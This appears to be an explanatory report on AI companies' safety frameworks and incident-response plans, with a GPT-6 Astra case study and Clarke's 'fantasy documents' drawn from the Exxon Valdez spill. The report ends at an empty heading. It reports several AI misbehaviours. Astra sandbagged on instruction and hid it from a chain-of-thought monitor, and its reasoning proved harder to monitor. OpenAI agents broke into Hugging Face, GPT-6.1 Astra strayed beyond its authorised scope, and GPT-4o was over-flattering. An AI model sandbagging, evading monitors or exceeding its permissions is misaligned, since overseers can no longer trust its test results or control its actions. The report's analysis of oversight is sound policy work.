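# What published AI safety frameworks and incident-response plans do, and how they perform in real incidents

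## What safety frameworks and incident-response plans contain

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, write two kinds of document about the dangers of those models. A safety framework states which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company applies it while training a model or deciding whether to release one. An incident-response plan sets out how an organisation detects, classifies, contains, reports and learns from an incident. The company uses it once something has gone wrong, or seems to have. Companies publish their frameworks, often at some length, but outsiders mostly see summaries of the response plans.

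Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google a Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include these three companies, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, describes such frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks. Every member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. The frameworks do not cover all of AI safety. OpenAI, for example, deals with bias and factual error outside its framework.

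### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta", and called its own estimates of the risk levels "speculative". Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and more than a dozen of them later published frameworks.

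Work on incident response began at about the same time but separately. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed a response framework for catastrophic risks that a developer's pre-release checks miss, and urged developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on a single industry-wide approach. It covered only models that a company serves through an interface it controls, because restrictions on a model's use are largely unenforceable once anyone can download it.

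California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting a "Safety and Security Framework".

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail plans for complying with the law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the same split, announcing its Frontier Governance Framework and saying that the Preparedness Framework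 "remains the foundation" of its approach. Each company now sets out its commitments in two frameworks that differ from each other.

### How an if-then rule works

A framework consists mainly of conditional promises: if a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company will apply safeguards or restrictions before going further. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as access limits, monitoring or isolation.

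The Frontier Model Forum finds that frameworks typically apply two tests in sequence. Developers first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further protection. They can still release a model that crosses this capability threshold if the safeguards they have added reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Forum argues that this structure suits dangers that have not materialised yet, because a company can commit itself in advance without paying for protections years too early or starting on them too late.

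The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown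 flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group can accept the result, find that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm). A Safeguards Report then describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and how well that protection works. The group makes a recommendation, the chief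 executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

The rule is less mechanical than "if-then" implies. OpenAI uses both test scores and "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leadership appoints the advisory group and can make decisions without it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California's SB 53 requires, and in the EU it serves as the public summary of another document, OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

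| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, in places beyond what law requires | Meeting legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
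| Risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none for harmful manipulation |
| What follows from a level | A list of safeguards for each level; at Critical, a halt to development | No list by tier; no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
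| Sudden danger | Fast-track review by the Safety Advisory Group | Summary of the incident-response plan |

The fifth row matters most to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a rule. The top cyber tier in the Governance Framework repeats the Critical threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but leaves out the halt to development. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations, tailored to the model's capability and how the company deploys it. The legal document covers smaller harms and more kinds of risk than the voluntary one, but at any given level it makes fewer commitments that an outsider could check.

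The Governance Framework is also limited in scope. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight mechanisms. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement. It commits more firmly to assessing the framework at least every 12 months and to publishing a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update.

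OpenAI has changed since both documents were written. In August 2026 it said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month it dissolved the Preparedness team and passed its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written digest of press reports. The 2023 framework had given that team the groundwork of testing and monitoring. The Governance Framework of May still lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

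### The response plan, as far as the public can see it

A response plan is organized by stages rather than by the thresholds a framework uses. OpenAI has not published its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The only public description is section 2.6 of the Governance Framework, which is about two pages long. The plan applies to the "critical safety incidents" that SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, and to other safety incidents as well. A separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan may also cover some reportable events.

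Incident response starts with detection, for which OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees who raise a concern, user feedback, notice from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then triage the event by deciding whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Escalation means passing a signal to people with the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI says it escalates incidents "as appropriate" under procedures in the unpublished plan.

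Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact and, if necessary, contain the incident. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by halting runs or revoking credentials (these examples are not from the summary). OpenAI also determines whether it is legally required to report the incident and whether other outreach is advisable, and it commits to meeting the required deadlines. It promises steps towards longer-term fixes after the investigation and "may" hold a retrospective "if needed".

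OpenAI leaves out several elements found in incident plans in other fields. It gives no severity levels, so outsiders cannot tell how it distinguishes a minor problem from an emergency. It sets no time limits of its own for triage, escalation or containment, and does not say which job title or team may stop a training or test run. It also does not define "AI safety incident" or commit to warning third parties whom a model has harmed. The fast-track clause in the Preparedness Framework lets staff ask for an urgent review and tells the advisory group's chair to coordinate with leadership "for immediate reaction as needed", but it does not supply any of these missing elements.

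OpenAI's private plan almost certainly contains more than the company has published. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published the companies' answers to a survey, in which OpenAI mentioned escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this private, since a list of monitoring methods would help anyone trying to avoid them. But an attacker would seem to gain little from learning an escalation deadline, such as a hypothetical rule that the most severe class of incident must reach an executive within an hour.

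A company may include its incident-response arrangements in its safety framework, as OpenAI did. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, likewise has a heading for "serious incident response readiness". Information from incidents should also feed back into the framework. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, and a serious incident can require it to update the safety report on a model covered by EU law. But either document can apply without the other, because a model may cross a threshold without an incident, and an incident may involve a model below every threshold.

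### What other companies publish

Probably no rival publishes a fuller response plan, though the evidence is incomplete. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies and found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find promises to notify governments. Anthropic would tell a US government entity if a model needed protections above the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with authorities if a model reaches one of its capability thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on a model's capabilities, so an accident with a less capable model would trigger neither.

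That comparison came out shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says its December 2025 compliance framework does cover how the company responds to safety incidents. The November findings do not show what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published since the law took effect.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, makes the most specific claims. The July survey included a checklist of emergency measures, on which xAI ticked two, the tested abilities to roll back a model and to restrict one. Zhipu ticked both and added round-the-clock contacts with government agencies and a formal plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. By the November edition, it also claimed to have run a full live drill. The companies reported all of this themselves, and a ticked box is weak evidence of a working roster. Still, the list shows that a company could disclose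 this much in a few lines without revealing anything sensitive.

### Four functions, and three ways to ask whether a document works

Why write such documents at all? They can serve four functions, and their authors appeal to each of them.

A framework can guide decisions by settling, before the pressure of a launch, what evidence would hold a model back. It can also reassure outsiders. OpenAI's has a chapter headed "Building trust", and the company wants the public, governments and its peers to trust that it follows its policy. Frameworks and incident-response plans can both help build routines, which several people can carry out together without working them out afresh each time. In 2023, OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory". Publishing either document supports accountability because it gives others a standard to judge the company by. Anthropic endorsed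 SB 53 partly because developers would have to answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks.

These functions can conflict. Loose wording may be enough to reassure, and it leaves staff free to use their judgement, but it gives critics little to measure conduct against. OpenAI says it may hold a retrospective if needed, for example, so it could skip every one without contradicting that statement.

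"Does it work?" is also too blunt a question to put to a real incident. It helps to split it into three.

A published framework can describe much more than a company has put into practice. In the July 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI both described their frameworks as published with "Implementation in progress", rather than "substantially implemented" or "fully implemented". It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company followed its response plan, because they can compare its conduct only with the summary.

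Staff can follow a plan exactly and still find that it was written for a different kind of event. OpenAI designed its Governance Framework mainly for models it has released, but the model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 was unreleased.

Whether the document reduced harm is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had successfully used its rollback mechanism after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering to users. This is decent evidence that OpenAI can withdraw a released model, but not that a written plan reduced harm, because engineers who noticed the problem might well have rolled the model back without one.

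## Guiding decisions with capability thresholds

A capability threshold guides a decision only if staff can tell when a model has reached it and reaching it commits the company to do something it might otherwise have skipped. The fullest public record of a company applying a threshold concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the upper of two levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written very little about what should happen at that level.

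### From a test score to a finding

The rule is most mechanical in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes four tests of laboratory knowledge staff used to judge whether Astra had reached High, the lower level. Each test had a mark based on human experts' scores, and reaching it would suggest that the model had crossed the threshold.

| Test | Mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
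|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored above the mark on three of four tests, but on hands-on knowledge it did so only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. That choice is reasonable, since a model that refuses dangerous questions would otherwise look less capable than it is. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be very informative. The framework has no formula for converting three out of four into a verdict, so the decision required "holistic judgment". OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that later laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

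For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four harder tests, and Astra fell short of the pass mark on all of them. OpenAI was less sure of these pass marks, which it called preliminary even after consulting a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests.

A test score below a capability threshold deserves less trust than one above it. OpenAI treats any score as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may draw out more. A newer worry is that a model might underperform on purpose, or "sandbag". OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably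 catch covert sandbagging.

Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment measured its ability to sandbag and gives no evidence that it does so on its own. But threshold rules are triggered by test scores, so a model that can hide its capabilities could keep a rule from ever being triggered.

### An undefined pass mark

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not state how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the phrase could apply to any dangerous capability at any level, so readers learn almost nothing from it about what the High threshold specifically requires.

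OpenAI can meet the test in several ways. For malicious users, for example, it can argue that nobody can extract the dangerous ability, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff decide case by case how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. The critique is harsher about safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, where OpenAI can rely on good behaviour in tests. A model with harmful goals could behave well in every test and act on them only after release.

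Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Staff measured this by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 OpenAI called that approach flawed and dropped it. The critique agrees, because a protected model may refuse a plain question in a test but answer it when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals. The newer rule addresses a better question, but it is less clear because it has no stated pass mark.

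The revision also removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the risks the thresholds cover (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on how people may use its products, so no level of persuasive ability can trigger the framework's safeguards.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to an update on voluntary commitments that OpenAI (2025) published before that year's Paris AI summit. The critique advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. The framework's wording is loose enough to allow that, but the wording alone does not show that leadership has used this latitude.

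### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI had planned as though every new model might reach its High capability threshold in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as High in that area.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. In response, the company said it was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It had also begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

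Eleven days after that pause began, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the score because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one from memory. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained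 full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

It is unclear whether this meets the definition of Critical. One of the definition's two routes requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples cover a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these were too few, but it chose the interpretation that was more burdensome for itself and treated the definition as met.

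Two days later OpenAI released the model. It had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack others and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The safeguards against criminal use included the model's own refusals and further filters. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

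The evidence on unauthorised action was more mixed. In tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the content of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, up from 48%, but did not test whether the model evades monitors. In OpenAI's own tests, a monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every attack on the decoy systems.

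OpenAI considered all this and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Path to Astra* reports the test results but does not give a level they had to reach. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so they don't show whether leadership followed or overruled its advice. On 9 September, the company added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

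According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team was broken up in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### What OpenAI had settled in advance

The framework defined Critical and established that a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI worked out most of the rest in about four weeks.

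| Question | Written in April 2025 | Decided in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical in cybersecurity? | Either of two described abilities | Astra's attacks on a browser, an operating system and V8 are enough |
| What if a model only might be Critical? | Start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold | Tighten controls at once and pause work that misses them |
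| What happens to development? | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Continue the work that meets the new controls |
| Which safeguards does Critical require? | Examples for High only | Stronger isolation, encryption, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests before internal use |
| Who may use the dangerous abilities? | Access for trusted users is one option among several | A small group of testers first |

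Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as slowing development on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework uses the word "halt", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI continuing smaller-scale work under the stricter controls.

OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, whereas the halt applies to models that have reached that level. This is hard to reconcile with its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, in which OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The better defence is that the rule requires OpenAI only to *specify* adequate safeguards, and the company published a list of controls along with its finding. On that reading, the halt could end almost immediately. Safeguards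 also had to sufficiently minimise the risk while development continued, but OpenAI again judged what was sufficient.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 version, and two weeks before the designation the company had said only that it would revise the framework. The critique had already identified the lack of a written response to Critical as an important gap. OpenAI therefore lost much of the advantage of settling its rules for Critical cyber capability before a launch was near.

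### Two other decisions

Anthropic's first use of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, in May 2025, comes closer to the intended design. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches protections to a model's capabilities. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it said it had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and added protections against people seeking help with such weapons.

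The trigger resembles OpenAI's finding of 7 August, but Anthropic had already written the standard that its own finding brought into force. Staff only had to decide whether the standard applied and whether they had met it. However, Anthropic activated the safeguards and launched the model at the same time, so the public record shows that a threshold can add protections to a release, but not that it can stop one.

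In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The obstacle appears to have been doubt about the model's behaviour rather than its capability level, since OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level. This is better evidence than the Astra release that safety tests can override a launch date, but it is weaker evidence for the framework itself, because OpenAI credited its "safety standards" in general and named no clause.

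### When rivals change the rule

Thresholds are hardest to keep when a competitor may ignore them. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's summary, it must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

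The reasoning is that safeguards at one company achieve less once the same ability is available elsewhere without them. The critique approves of the clause with reservations. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but it prefers a public promise to a quiet retreat and suggests that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its posts on Astra. It may not need to, because its advisory group already considers the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have deployed when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's careless release could therefore slightly lower the standard for safeguards in each decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

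Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is instead built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic's change applies when a rival is merely close behind, while OpenAI's clause requires a rival to have already released something dangerous.

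Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework drops the promise to pause when the race between developers is close. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Its critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, and the leading companies are nearly always in one.

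Both arguments depend on how others would react to a pause. Anthropic is largely right if rivals would carry on regardless, but the critics are right if a public pause would push rivals or governments to act. A company that has given up the promise will find it harder to discover which is true. Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the promise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incident.

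One possible solution is for companies to share thresholds. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common capability limits that a company's models could cross only after the company showed it had adequate safeguards. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and the measurement problem remains. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

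### Did the document cause the decision?

Apart from the halt, OpenAI's handling of Astra broadly matched its framework, but this does not show that the framework caused the company's actions.

OpenAI had another reason to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face less than a month before the finding of 7 August. According to the system card, the company had already imposed strict controls on training and testing because of that incident when it found that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The delay could mean that the framework worked when a model first approached Critical, but it could equally have been a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

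OpenAI's commercial motives also leave it unclear whether its framework shaped the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, so it had reason both to release Astra quickly and to avoid a second attack by one of its models. Even without a framework, a prudent seller of such tools might do roughly the same thing and restrict the strongest functions to selected partners.

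The best evidence for the framework is in the 18 August post, which shows that OpenAI tied a specific, expensive measure to the threshold and distinguished it from the measures that covered other models. OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

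Even here, the finding may have mattered more than the framework, since staff who had watched a model find its own way into well-protected systems would probably have wanted more monitoring anyway. But without a framework, OpenAI would have been less likely to announce within a day that it could not rule out a level of danger with a published definition. The framework seems to have influenced when OpenAI raised the alarm and what it told the public, but it is much less certain how far it determined the strictness of the safeguards.

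A better test would be a case in which leadership wanted to release a model and a finding under the framework stopped it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra might be such a case, but the public account does not show whether leadership wanted to release it. The framework gives OpenAI's employees, but not outsiders, the right to request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels, subject to limits for sensitive information.

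## Reassuring outsiders

People outside an AI company cannot attend its safety reviews, so they judge it largely by what it publishes. The company benefits when they believe what it says, because customers sign contracts and regulators leave it alone. But a careless company benefits as much as a careful one, and it can write much the same document. Sociologists studied this problem in older industries long before AI companies published safety frameworks.

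### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for responding to disasters that nobody had ever brought under control, including plans to rebuild a society after nuclear war, evacuate the area around a melting reactor, and clean up an enormous oil spill. He called these plans fantasy documents. Managers used them to convince audiences that dangerous systems were safe and that experts were in charge. The plans could serve this purpose whether or not anyone could carry them out.

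Clarke later described where the phrase came from in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, he visited Valdez, the Alaskan port where tankers load oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. In the public library, he found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He told a former oil worker that the plans "read like fantasy documents".

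Organisations write fantasy documents when they have to show control over a danger that they have no experience of controlling. An electricity company that plans for snowstorms can write down what its crews did last winter, and an organisation under no pressure to reassure anyone can admit that it doesn't know what to do. Guillén (2001), in a review of Clarke's book, points out that Clarke does not blame executives alone, because regulators, courts, consultants, local governments and protest groups all push for a plan and help to shape it. An organisation can therefore produce a fantasy document without anyone lying.

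Planners produce a reassuring plan by likening an unfamiliar danger to a familiar one and borrowing the methods that work on the familiar one. Clarke discusses this in the chapter "Apparent Affinities: Normalizing Danger through Simile". Electricity companies deal with storms and floods constantly but rarely with nuclear accidents, so they based their nuclear accident plans on their natural disaster plans. But the two kinds of disaster differ in important ways. Moving hundreds of thousands of people off Long Island takes a long time even if they all cooperate, and emergency workers might look after their own families instead of staying at their posts.

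Guillén explains that comparing an unprecedented event to storms and train wrecks turns uncertainty into risk. Nobody can put odds on an event that has no precedent, but once managers class it with familiar disasters, they can estimate its probability, budget for it and call the risk acceptable. Clarke also describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace whom in the chain of command if people died, and which led members of Congress to ask who would be left to write letters.

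### The plan for Prince William Sound

Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of seven oil companies, ran the pipeline's terminal at Valdez. Alaska required the company to have a plan for spills from tankers crossing Prince William Sound. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef there and spilled about 258,000 barrels of crude oil.

Alyeska had planned for a spill very similar to the Exxon Valdez spill. *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), the US government's report to the President, noted that the plan included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons in Prince William Sound. Alyeska estimated that crews would recover about half the oil at sea, and set itself a target of five hours for the initial response.

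The clean-up barge was under repair that night, and its equipment was not on board. Workers needed ten hours to load and prepare it and another five to tow it to the ship, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to Alyeska from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Alaska Oil Co-op Accused of Plan to Ignore Spills* (1991) reported a congressional finding that crews recovered fewer than 3,000 barrels in the first 72 hours. *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), an investigation by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for what it considered the most likely spill.

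| | In Alyeska's plan | In March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the barge | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Barge at the spill | Within 5 hours | After about 15 hours |
| Conditions | Daylight and summer weather | Darkness and poor weather |
| Oil recovered | About half, at sea, at once or later | About 1% in the first 72 hours |
| Size of spill | 8.4 million gallons in the largest scenario | Over 10 million gallons, with equipment assembled for 42,000 to 84,000 |

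The late barge may be the least important failure, though it is the most obvious, because Alyeska could have kept to its timetable and still lost most of the oil. The NTSB called the delay unwarranted but concluded that it had no material effect on the clean-up, because the spill was too big for the equipment.

The unrealistic part was Alyeska's recovery estimate. Coast Guard officials told the GAO that crews can typically recover at most 10 to 15% of the oil after a major spill. An expert whom the GAO consulted estimated that crews could recover 35 to 45% in ideal conditions with all the extra equipment that had reached the Sound by August 1989. Alyeska had promised to recover more than that with far less equipment.

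Clarke argues in the University of Chicago Press essay that the planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill in open water. The resulting estimates could look precise. Of 4,000 barrels, the planners expected 400 to evaporate or weather away, skimmers to collect 1,000, another 1,000 to disperse, and 1,600 to reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. According to Clarke, nobody had ever recovered even 20% of a spill on open water.

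Some people at Alyeska knew the company was less prepared than it claimed. According to documents in the Los Angeles Times report, James Woodle, the marine superintendent at Valdez, warned the company's president in 1984 that there was serious doubt Alyeska could clean up even a medium-sized spill. Woodle also said he had refused to sign letters assuring the state that the company had enough people and equipment. In 1988 a vice president wrote that a fast response to the middle of the Sound was impossible with the equipment available. Alyeska denied ever meaning to mislead regulators or evade its duties. It had also not promised that beaches would stay clean, since its largest spill scenario included long-term work on the shore.

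Guillén criticises Clarke for wavering on whether the plans do harm or merely fail to help. In parts of the book the documents seem to change nothing about how an organisation works, while towards the end they make it less vigilant. Guillén suspects that the later view is right but wants better support for it. Skinner and Reilly lean the same way, writing that the plans "arguably served to reinforce a dangerous complacency". However, the GAO found a simpler cause of complacency in the 12 years during which about 8,700 tankers had crossed the Sound without a major accident. The plan may have added to that confidence, but it is hard to say how much.

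AI companies meet both of Clarke's conditions. They face pressure from laws and customers to show control over catastrophic risks, and none of them has ever had to control an AI catastrophe. They also borrow from plans for more familiar dangers. The stages in OpenAI's public summary of its incident-response plan closely resemble those of an ordinary cybersecurity plan. This resemblance is useful for an incident that staff can end by revoking a password, but less reliable if the model they want to contain is trying to evade containment.

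AI companies have been more candid than Alyeska in one respect. OpenAI has admitted that some of its risk estimates and tiers are tentative. Clarke recommends something similar, arguing that society would be safer if organisations openly admitted the limits of their control. But AI companies have also made fewer promises that anyone could test. Alyeska committed in writing to getting a barge to a spill within five hours and recovering half the oil, so investigators could show that it fell short. OpenAI's summary sets no deadline of its own for containing anything.

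### Policies on display and audits of paperwork

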